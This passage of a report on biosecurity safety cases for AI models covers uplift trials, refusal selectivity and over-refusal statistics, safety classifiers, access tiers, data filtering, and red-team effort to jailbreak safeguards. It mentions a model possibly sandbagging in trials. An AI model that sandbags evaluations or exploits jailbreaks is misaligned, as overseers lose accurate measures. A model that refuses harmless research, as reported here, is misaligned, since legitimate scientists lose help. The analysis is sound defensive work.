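There were so few successes that two more in the model group would have raised its rate from 5.2% to 7.8%, above the other group's 6.6%. The model group's lower rate therefore doesn't prove that the models didn't help.

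A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs for a study to detect a given difference:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call its power. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%:

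n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0044 ≈ 320

The trial would have needed roughly 320 people per group, about four times as many as it had. It was planned to a slightly different standard, a test for improvement only with 90% power, which would require about 350 per group.

The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. With those rates, the formula gives a little over 70 people per group under their standard. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for beginners than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

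The trial does limit how large the effect could be. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large drop to a success rate about two and a half times as high. They are very hard to reconcile with a jump from 6.6% to 25%. For the models in the trial, this gives some reassurance to a developer whose threshold for serious uplift is fivefold, but not to one whose threshold is twofold.

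Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how much a given uplift would change the risk of a very large human-caused outbreak. The forecasters put the chance of one in 2028 at 0.3%, counting accidents as well as attacks. They raised the figure to 0.7% when asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants finished with models and 5% without. In their judgement, a fivefold increase in the completion rate would roughly double the risk. These estimates are opinions, but they are one of the few attempts to connect a trial result to the kind of yearly harm that the safety case's threshold T measures.

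Researchers can make uplift easier to detect by running larger trials or by measuring steps that around half the participants complete. With the same number of participants, a trial can detect a change from 50% to 70% more reliably than one from 5% to 7%. However, success at one step is a weaker proxy for success at the whole pathway. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish, which leaves room for uplift to show. The Boston trial had the opposite problem because hardly anybody finished in either group. The Los Alamos team also proposes splitting a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would help with both problems.

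### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Even a well-measured null result doesn't show why the model didn't help, and the reason determines how long the result will hold. If participants lacked the manual skill for the task, better models might change little, but if the model gave them bad advice, the next one could give better advice.

The original analysis of the DNA-assembly task counted 60 people in the model group who requested materials, and classed 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded, so it seemed at first that the other 44 had known what to use but lacked the skill to do the lab work.

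*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Of the 60, 27 used an incorrect combination, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

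Choosing the pieces required only analysis, which a model ought to be good at, but the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong. Hong and colleagues also noticed the incorrect suggestions, but the way they coded the requests made it unclear how many people the errors had stopped. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better.

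If good advice had put all 60 people on the right track and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the right pieces in 2025 may also have been more capable at the bench. The reanalysis also tested only the newer models' advice, without a new set of novices in a laboratory, so it shows that one obstacle has shrunk but doesn't measure the remaining ones.

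The Boston trial gives some support to an older argument about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and struggle to write down. Romero-Severson and colleagues state the traditional view that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person in biology. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone do a task teaches what a written answer can't. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, model users grew less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models grew more convinced that they were missing out.

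If hands-on skill were a lasting barrier, novices would remain unable to complete any pathway that required laboratory work, however good the models became, and a developer could leave those pathways unrestricted.

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term “tacit knowledge” covers abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to carry out a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so misuse may not require the years of expert judgement that people cite as reassurance. They point out that American universities awarded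 about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering biological systems.

The degree statistics show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learn it from teachers, and the person in a developer's threat model may be alone. The Boston trial is better evidence of whether people can learn without a teacher, and it partly favours SecureBio. More than half of the group without AI taught themselves to grow human cells in eight weeks, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But at most 18% of either group produced the virus, and the wrong pieces of DNA can't fully explain that low rate, because the researchers supplied the DNA for that task.

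So hands-on skill does seem to slow novices down and stop some of them, at least over eight weeks. The evidence doesn't show that it would stop a determined person with a year to spend, and nobody has run a trial of that length among those described here. The claim that the simplest routes need only basic skills is also difficult for outsiders to check, since the details that would prove it are ones that SecureBio has good reason to keep to itself. A developer could reasonably count lack of skill as something that lowers the odds on a pathway. Treating it as a permanent lock would be unwise, especially when a model that can interpret photographs of an experiment may help with some of the very skills in question. (In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image.)

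### How long a null result stays valid

The Boston trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. METR, which evaluates AI models and employs a senior author of the trial, notes that companies launched four new leading models during the trial. By December 2026, the models in the trial were several generations old.

A null result applies to the models tested and to people with as much practice using them as the participants had. To apply it to a newer model, a developer needs some reason to think that whatever held the participants back would still do so. The transcript reanalysis suggests a way to check, which is to ask the new model the questions on which the old model's advice failed. The old result still carries some weight where the new model also fails, but it no longer applies to the parts of the task where the new model succeeds. By this test, the finding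 on DNA assembly had stopped applying by November 2026 at the latest, which removed the best reason for thinking that current models can't help a novice through the whole sequence.

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% of novices with models to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may be right, but their first forecasts were far too high, and they may have overcorrected.

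Positive results stay valid longer than null results. If novices did better with a model in 2025, they'll probably do better with its successors too, unless the developer adds safeguards. This is a problem for scoping claims, which depend on null results for every pathway except one.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for the models released in between. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of the cost of building a major biology benchmark. Most of that cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is cheap. Labor is scarcer than money, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using a few large trials to find exactly where models help, then turning those points into tests that anyone can run on a new model. Both proposals are consistent with the claim in *BioTIER*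 that uplift studies are too slow, costly and ethically constrained to replace tests of the models themselves.

Six months is a long time between trials when models improve this quickly. METR considers the gap tolerable if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. Developers can't do that with open-weight models, because they can't recall them after release. Reflection AI, which releases such models, says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable ones. Such a company needs a null result before release, with enough margin to cover whatever users later learn to do with the model.

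Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test, could make a null result unreliable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that Claude Opus 4.6 came out slightly less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's trials with experts because it recognised the trial and underperformed. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a developer that wants to leave a pathway open because of a null result should check the transcripts for signs of sandbagging as well as for honest mistakes.

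## How narrowly a restriction can be aimed

A developer restricts a single pathway mainly to spare everyone who uses the rest of the field. Whether it succeeds depends on two rates, which testers have to measure together:

refusal rate = harmful requests refused ÷ all harmful requests

answer rate = harmless requests answered ÷ all harmless requests

A restriction is selective if the model refuses a high percentage of the requests it is meant to block and answers a high percentage of the rest. Both rates are needed, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect refusal rate and a model with no safeguards has a perfect answer rate. Adding the two percentages and subtracting 100 gives a rough selectivity score. A model that refused requests at random would score about 0, however often it refused, and a model that made no mistakes would score 100.

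A model has to answer a very high share of harmless questions because harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 out of a million biology questions are harmful, and that a model refuses 95% of those and answers 98% of the rest. It refuses 95 harmful questions and about 20,000 harmless ones.

### Why the difficulty lies at the boundary

Most requests are easy to sort. A model should explain to a student how cells make proteins and refuse to help someone plan an attack. A harder case is one of *BioTIER*'s sample prompts, in which a scientist asks for help rewriting a research proposal that a biosafety committee has flagged. The message could come from an honest scientist who explained the work badly or from someone trying to get a dangerous project past the committee, and a filter that checks only the message has to treat them the same way.

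A developer can make a restriction more selective in two ways. It can get better at distinguishing similar-looking requests that differ in substance, such as questions about how a vaccine works and how to defeat one. When the requests are identical, it needs information from outside the text, such as who is asking. Moving the line between allowed and blocked topics only reduces the number of harmful requests allowed by blocking more legitimate ones, or the reverse.

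### What BioTIER measured

SecureBio built its refusal test around this boundary. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and reviewers had to approve each one unanimously. The top tier has 249 prompts on narrow, high-risk topics, which a model should refuse to answer for any general user. Another 149 concern dual-use research and should be answered only for verified researchers. The remaining 144 should be answered for everyone. Ten of the 24 themes in this open tier are deliberately close to the boundary, such as vaccines, epidemiology and the history of weapons programmes.

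Models should refuse an anonymous user's prompts in the first two tiers, so SecureBio combines these tiers into one refusal score covering 398 restricted prompts. The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. Three other AI models judged whether each response contained what the prompt asked for. A wrong answer still counted as an answer, so the refusal score bounds how much information a user could get but doesn't measure how useful it would be. The researchers did not try to get past the safeguards.

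The models refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the restricted prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the open prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%, and its mistakes clustered in the themes near the boundary.

Because of that clustering, how often users are refused depends on what they ask. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of the 144 open prompts and refused about 34, and 60 of the 144 were near the boundary. If all the mistaken refusals had been among those 60, the model would have refused 57% of them and none of the other prompts. In that case, a school biology teacher might never be refused, while an epidemiologist would be refused often. The test has a much larger share of borderline questions than everyday traffic does, so its refusal rate is probably higher than the average user's and lower than some specialists'.

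SecureBio also found that Anthropic's models refused conceptual questions more often, while other developers' models tended to refuse only practical ones. A restriction meant to deny a novice months of practical coaching seems poorly targeted if it also blocks explanations of concepts. Anthropic emphasises detailed and repeated guidance in its own account of the novice pathway, though it might reply that concepts help too.

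### A gap that the average hides

A model can have a high refusal score and still have a serious gap in what it refuses. According to *BioTIER*, one theme in the top tier accounted for 42–45% of the restricted prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. For safety reasons, the paper does not name the theme.

A developer relying on a scoping claim therefore can't assume from an average of 96% that the restriction covers the chosen pathway. If the missing theme is a necessary step on that pathway, the model helps with it almost as freely as an unrestricted model would. The gap may matter less if the model refuses to help with other steps on the pathway. A developer can find out only by checking the score for each step. The shared gap also suggests that many developers based their restrictions on similar assumptions about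 what is dangerous.

A strict model also protects less when a permissive one is available. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and adding the rest of the panel raised the total only to 388. The test didn't grade DeepSeek's answers, which may well have been worse than a leading model's. But where they were good enough, the stricter developers' refusals hindered legitimate users without denying an attacker much.

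### How the rates move after release

Developers keep adjusting their safeguards, so a score describes a model on a particular date. SecureBio repeated the test on four models on 2 July 2026, weeks after its first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's had stayed at 95%. The answer rates of all four models changed by no more than about two percentage points.

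The Gemini result is the most encouraging, because refusals rose by 28 points with almost no effect on harmless questions. In May the refusals came from the model itself, but by July nearly all of them came from a block outside the model, which suggests Google had added or tightened a separate filter.

SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular runs since October, in which the answer rate also changed. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the open prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the restricted ones. Grok 4.7, by contrast, refused 88.5% of the restricted prompts in early October and about 80% a month later.

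| Model and date of test (2026) | Restricted prompts refused | Open prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | about 99% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, April | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October | 88.5% | 97–99% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | about 80% | 97–99% |

Grok 4.7 has the highest rough selectivity score here, at over 85 in October, against about 73 for Sonnet 4.6 and 56 for Opus 5.5 in November. But the score weights both kinds of mistake equally, and no developer considers them equally bad. On the November figures, Opus 5.5 refuses about 19 percentage points more of the biology questions that a model should refuse than Grok 4.7 does, and about 41 points more of the harmless ones. Assuming that a model should refuse one biology question in 10,000, the stricter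 setting of Opus 5.5 does less harm overall only if wrongly answering one restricted question is at least 22,000 times as harmful as wrongly refusing a harmless one.

A ratio of that size is easy to defend for help that could contribute to a pandemic, but much harder to defend for the milder dual-use prompts. The ratio in practice is probably lower, since everyday questions include fewer borderline cases than the test.

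Some refusals of open prompts are avoidable even when a model refuses nearly all restricted ones. Opus 4.8 refused 94.9% of the restricted prompts in May, almost as many as Opus 4.7, but answered at least 86.3% of the open ones, compared with 78.7% for Opus 4.7. The trade-off between the two rates isn't fixed, so a developer can make a restriction more selective by implementing it better.

### What researchers run into

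Scientists who use these models have complained about the low answer rates. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, who said of using leading models for bioengineering in May 2026 that "my daily experience is one of frustration." LatchBio's benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, tests AI agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 that conceal a hazard, because an agent may encounter a risk partway through a project that looked harmless at the start.

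In September, a researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models to explain a laboratory technique that prepares patients' samples so that scientists can identify the microbes in them. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds and that all the others answered. The biologist scored the best answers, from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and the answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The biologist both wrote and graded the only question, so the scores are weak evidence of the models' general quality. But the test does show a user turning to models with weaker safeguards because a stricter one refused to help with ordinary clinical research.

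The same post criticizes Claude's refusals as erratic. Within one week, a Claude Opus model refused test questions about the structure of DNA and a basic term in sequence analysis, but freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. If that is right, the safeguard was blocking harmless questions and allowing discussion it should have blocked, so making it stricter or looser wouldn't have fixed both problems.

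Complaints can't show how common over-refusal is, since people rarely post about questions that a model answered. SecureBio called over-refusal a minority failure among the generally available models in its original panel, but Opus 5.5 has since refused far more of the open prompts than any of those models did.

### Aiming a classifier at a threat model

The most selective safeguards in wide use are classifiers. Anthropic's published accounts describe how a company aims one.

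The developer starts with its threat model and lists the uses of concern, which are the kinds of help the person in that model would need. It then writes a set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, describing what the restriction covers and what it doesn't. The rules for harmless material matter as much as the rules for dangerous material, because the classifier has to learn to tell the two apart. The developer uses these rules to produce training examples and trains the classifier on them.

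Once the model is in use, the classifier checks each request and the answer as the model produces it. Checking both helps because a question can seem more or less dangerous than the answer it leads to. The classifier has to be fast, so Anthropic also runs slower, more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for misuse that the first check missed.

The developer also chooses a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. A wider margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a dangerous request, but it also blocks more users doing harmless work. Finally, the developer tests the classifier on dangerous and harmless material, rewrites the rules where it made mistakes, and retrains it.

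Tests can show whether a classifier covers its threat model. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers on three sets of biology material. The classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer for 64.6% of WMDP questions and 72.3% of Virology Capabilities Test questions. They blocked 100% of the material from an internal trial in which people planned an attack.

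Anthropic wasn't trying to reach 100% on the first two figures, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the classifier failed. Both sets leave out the questions most directly related to the threat model because those questions could contain hazardous information. WMDP uses stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and the virology test excludes clearly hazardous information. Many of the remaining questions fall outside the pathway Anthropic was trying to block, so a perfectly aimed classifier would let some of them through.

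By the same reasoning, a higher figure on the proxies isn't necessarily better. If half of the WMDP questions were harmless in practice, blocking 64.6% of the set would mean blocking harmless questions that made up at least 14.6% of it. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the blocked questions should have been blocked. The 100% figure is more relevant because that material came from the kind of project the classifier was meant to stop. But the figure comes from one trial that Anthropic designed around its own threat model, so it shows that the classifier covers the pathway as Anthropic defined it, not whether the definition was right.

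Anthropic's report also describes an experiment in which the company quickly retrained a classifier to stop newly found jailbreaks. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share of harmless questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that more training examples of harmless advanced biology would reduce this. Without them, each rushed update could make the classifier block a little more ordinary science.

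Anthropic argued that a classifier that blocks only a small number of uses also gives few people a reason to look for ways around it. If it blocked half of biology, thousands of frustrated scientists would have a motive to try.

### When the pathway widens

How selective a classifier can be depends on which pathway it has to block. The sustained coaching a novice needs looks fairly distinctive, but the help an expert wants can look exactly like professional research.

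In June 2026, Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 hand most biology and chemistry questions over to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough." It was worried about well-resourced attackers, and the new models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, they were better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect part of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

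This handover, which Anthropic calls a fallback, makes a wrong decision less harmful. A doctor whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. The handover also fits the idea of uplift, since the restriction withholds what the strongest model adds and leaves the rest available. But it is safe only if the weaker model doesn't provide serious help on the restricted pathway.

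In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out more of the harmless uses it should allow, consulted experts and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, and health professionals with clinical questions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

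The 85% fall shows that the original boundary was far wider than it had to be, as Anthropic had said from the start. Readers can't calculate the new answer rate from it, because Anthropic didn't publish how many harmless requests the classifier still catches. The company also didn't publish the share of dangerous requests that the new version stops, saying only that it still generally triggers on them. The remaining block is the hardest to shrink by rewriting rules because it covers dual-use research, where a legitimate request and a dangerous one may be identical.

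### Narrowing by person

Access tiers let a developer treat identical requests differently depending on who sends them. The developer keeps the restriction for the public and relaxes it for people or organisations it has vetted. The restriction is narrower because it applies to fewer people, though it still covers the same topic.

Suppose that 1,000 people want an answer to the same dual-use question, and that ten of them mean harm. Under a rule based on topic, the developer can answer all of them or none. If a vetting process instead approves 80% of the 990 legitimate users and 5% of the ten malicious ones, the developer can answer 792 legitimate users and, on average, 0.5 malicious ones. The other 198 legitimate users get no answer. Selectivity then depends on the quality of the vetting and on how many legitimate users can or will go through it.

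*BioTIER* recommends tiers of this sort. Only verified researchers who test whether safeguards work would have access to its top tier, while scientists whose institutions supervise them would have access to the middle tier. The paper adds that developers could still withhold answers to questions about select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. That exception would cover 92 of the 149 prompts in the middle tier, leaving verified researchers with access to only 57.

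OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms for using its general models with fewer restrictions. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, diagnostics, public health, data analysis and supervised teaching. The organisation must put a named person in charge of monitoring for insider threats and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

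A separate model, GPT-Rosalind, is OpenAI's most capable for life sciences. The company introduced it in April as a preview for selected business customers (Axios, *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*, 2026). OpenAI limits the preview to eligible institutions, and applicants it can't accept now may have to wait (OpenAI, *Request access*). In May the company added a programme that sponsors outside developers who build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026).

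Anthropic began exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025, after checking by hand that their organisations were legitimate and handled information securely. On 27 August 2026, it said that biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models rather than its strongest ones, and that it had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. Researchers can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the route to that model's advanced biology capabilities. Members still have safeguards, though more permissive ones.

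These programmes work well with restrictions aimed at novices. A scientist whose university vouches for her isn't a novice under any of the developers' definitions, so exempting her doesn't give novices access. The programmes work less well with restrictions aimed at experts, because the people who pass the vetting have the skills to misuse the model. The developer then has to judge intent as well as identity, which *BioTIER* lists among the unsolved problems, along with shared passwords and uneven oversight between institutions.

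Vetting also puts researchers at smaller institutions at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, but it offers the programme only to select institutions with service agreements. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a scientist objects that academics outside major research centres, including those in Brazil, get blanket refusals while selected organisations get access. The post is one person's complaint, but the requirements make the pattern plausible, because a small university laboratory studying a local outbreak may lack the security team and legal department that a large drug company already has.

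### Removing the knowledge

Like filters on requests, filters on training data can be measured by two rates, here the share of dangerous text they remove and the share of harmless text they keep. The developer wants both to be as high as possible. The Frontier Model Forum describes filters that search for particular terms and others that use a trained model to recognise dangerous content. Keyword filters take little computing power but are imprecise, because a paper on treating a disease and a manual for spreading it share much of their vocabulary.

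Two experiments from 2025 suggest that filtering training data can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about such threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Anthropic ran a filtering experiment covering CBRN weapons and reduced a model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, again without a notable loss elsewhere. That reduction is modest. On a test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%, it would lower a model's score from 34% to 31%.

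A filter for biological threats should easily preserve unrelated abilities, such as history or programming. The serious mistakes would be losses of neighbouring knowledge, such as legitimate virology, which a test of general ability barely measures. BioTIER's near-boundary prompts would be a more demanding check, provided that testers graded the accuracy of the answers, because a model that lacks knowledge may still respond confidently. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also far smaller than today's leading systems, which can infer more from the data left after filtering.

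Unlearning can work by training a finished model further on material that overwrites dangerous knowledge. How precisely it targets that knowledge depends on the list of things to remove. Researchers often use WMDP as that list, but WMDP consists of stand-ins and omits the most dangerous questions, which is also the problem with the classifier figures. A developer could remove everything in WMDP, lose some useful biology, and leave the most dangerous knowledge in place. A private list would be more precise, but outsiders couldn't check it.

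The Frontier Model Forum also mentions training specialised models, such as a model that excels at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge to help with weapons. This narrows the restriction by purpose, but the developer would have to build and maintain many models, and it is unclear how robust the gaps in their knowledge would be.

Removal is also slower to adjust than a classifier. In its retraining experiment, Anthropic made a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and tested it in one to two hours, though deploying it could take days longer. Restoring filtered knowledge requires further training of the main model. Removal also affects every user unless the developer keeps two versions of the model. It therefore best fits BioTIER's top tier, where hardly anyone needs an answer, and the paper recommends it there.

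O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for instance through a search tool. A user who already has the right documents can therefore recover some of the help that filtering removed. This makes filtering a better obstacle for novices than for experts, since a novice may not know which documents to look for. Consistent with this, participants in Scale AI and SecureBio's uplift study gained nothing from models on a problem for which they already had the key paper. Filtering hinders novices less once the model can search the internet, because the model can find the documents for them. A developer that relies on filtering then also has to restrict what the model reads.

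## How well a restriction holds against determined users

SecureBio's refusal test measures how a model responds when someone asks a restricted question directly. A person who wanted a weapon and had months to work on it wouldn't stop at the first refusal. Red-teaming estimates how much work that person would have to do to get harmful help along the restricted pathway. Measuring that effort, for example in hours per answer, is more useful than recording whether testers got through, because skilled testers nearly always do. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

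### How a red team measures effort

In Clymer and colleagues' exercise, specialists first write a representative set of the harmful requests a novice on pathway Y would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of successful requests against hours spent, then combines these curves and extends them to cover longer projects.

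If the developer kept banning the red team's accounts during a test like this, the testers would spend most of their time replacing them. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when an account would have been banned, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second red team works out how large the penalty should be.

The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has discovered. A real novice could use only a few answers a day, but a tester with a new jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests before the next update. The developer therefore also updates the safeguards after every three successful requests during the test.

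The developer must also decide how much to tell the testers. Testers who know the right answers can spot the model's mistakes, which a novice can't do, so giving them the answers makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. As a compromise, Clymer and colleagues withhold the answers but let testers submit as many attempts as they like and see the scores.

### Anthropic's results from 2025

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards describes two large exercises on earlier versions of its classifiers. In the first, the company invited 405 red-teamers, who spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get past the classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would.

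The second was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and they averaged 50.

That average leaves out everyone who failed. If the other 335 had each spent ten hours before giving up (an invented figure), the whole group would have spent 3,550 hours on four successes, or nearly 890 hours per success. The larger number is a better guide to what a person working alone should expect, but it hardly matters to a novice who can copy a published jailbreak.

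The four successful participants still had to work for each new answer. After answering seven questions, each needed at least three hours to answer the eighth, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. The challenge was easier than real misuse would be, because real attackers would have no grader to tell them how close they were.

The answers were also less detailed than the helpful-only model's, averaging about 4.8 points per question on Anthropic's scoring scheme, compared with 7.0. Anthropic says this is probably largely because participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. On one of the eight questions, participants' answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only model's.

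A small trial in the same report gives better evidence that a jailbreak can make a model less useful. Anthropic asked 24 people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience to spend up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did not differ significantly from the internet group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

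With eight people per group, a trial can reliably detect only a very large difference of about one and a half standard deviations, so the jailbreak may have helped somewhat without the trial detecting it. The gap between the jailbreak group and the helpful-only group is firmer evidence, since it was large enough to detect in such a small sample. Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak would leave users this far behind those with a helpful-only model.

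The company also gives reasons for caution about the two large exercises. The classifiers it deployed were smaller than the ones in the tests and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be easier to defeat. Some questions were easier to get answered than others, and an attacker's questions might be among the easy ones. Attackers would also adapt once classifiers became common. The classifiers Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3% of a stored set of attacks from an earlier bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses), compared with 93.1% for their predecessors. This partly answers the concern that the deployed classifiers could be easier to defeat, but it can't show how they will do against new attacks.

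### What testers have found since

The 2025 figures describe systems that Anthropic has since replaced. AISI has tested models from several companies. UKTN (2025) reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models.

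The increase varied by type of harm. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. We would expect this difference if developers had put their strongest safeguards on a few narrow pathways, and it suggests that concentrating effort works. Davies also found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks. Developers therefore have to build robust safeguards deliberately instead of relying on gains in capability.

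The clearest government result on a 2026 system comes from AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks with several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The result concerns cyberattacks, so it doesn't show how long GPT-5.5's biological safeguards would have lasted.

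OpenAI has since tested more heavily. For GPT-5.6, it supplemented human testing with an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI planned to continue the search after release. The figure measures OpenAI's effort, and an attacker might need far more or far less. In September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of actions. That suggests improvement, but the comparison doesn't show how many hours of attack either model would withstand.

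*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of getting past a model's safeguards ranges from $58 to more than $14,000, depending on the model. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, attackers with jailbreaking expertise found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack with an existing defence. If so, much of the gap between models reflects which defences developers have chosen to install, and developers of the less secure models could close it without new research.

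### From hours to harm

Six hours of work could deter someone who wanted a quick answer and barely slow down someone with a six-month project. Clymer and colleagues built their uplift model to convert red-team results into expected harm. For any situation, they calculate risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the person spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over everyone who tries, so a high chance of success after a year adds little if hardly anyone persists for a year.

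The model has three success curves: p_none for a world without the assistant, p_pre for the assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the assistant with them. Uplift is again the difference in risk, R_post − R_none.

The paper's printed formula for R_none uses p_pre, the helpful-only curve, but under the paper's own definitions, it should use p_none. The calculations here use p_none.

Safeguards enter the model as lost time:

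p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

where r is the number of requests, Q is how many a novice makes per day, and E(r) is the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a project needs 100 requests and a novice makes five a day. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If the safeguards cost another 30 days, the novice has the same answers on day 50, and the chance of success on day 50 equals what it would have been on day 20 without safeguards. Only people who persist that long get the full benefit.

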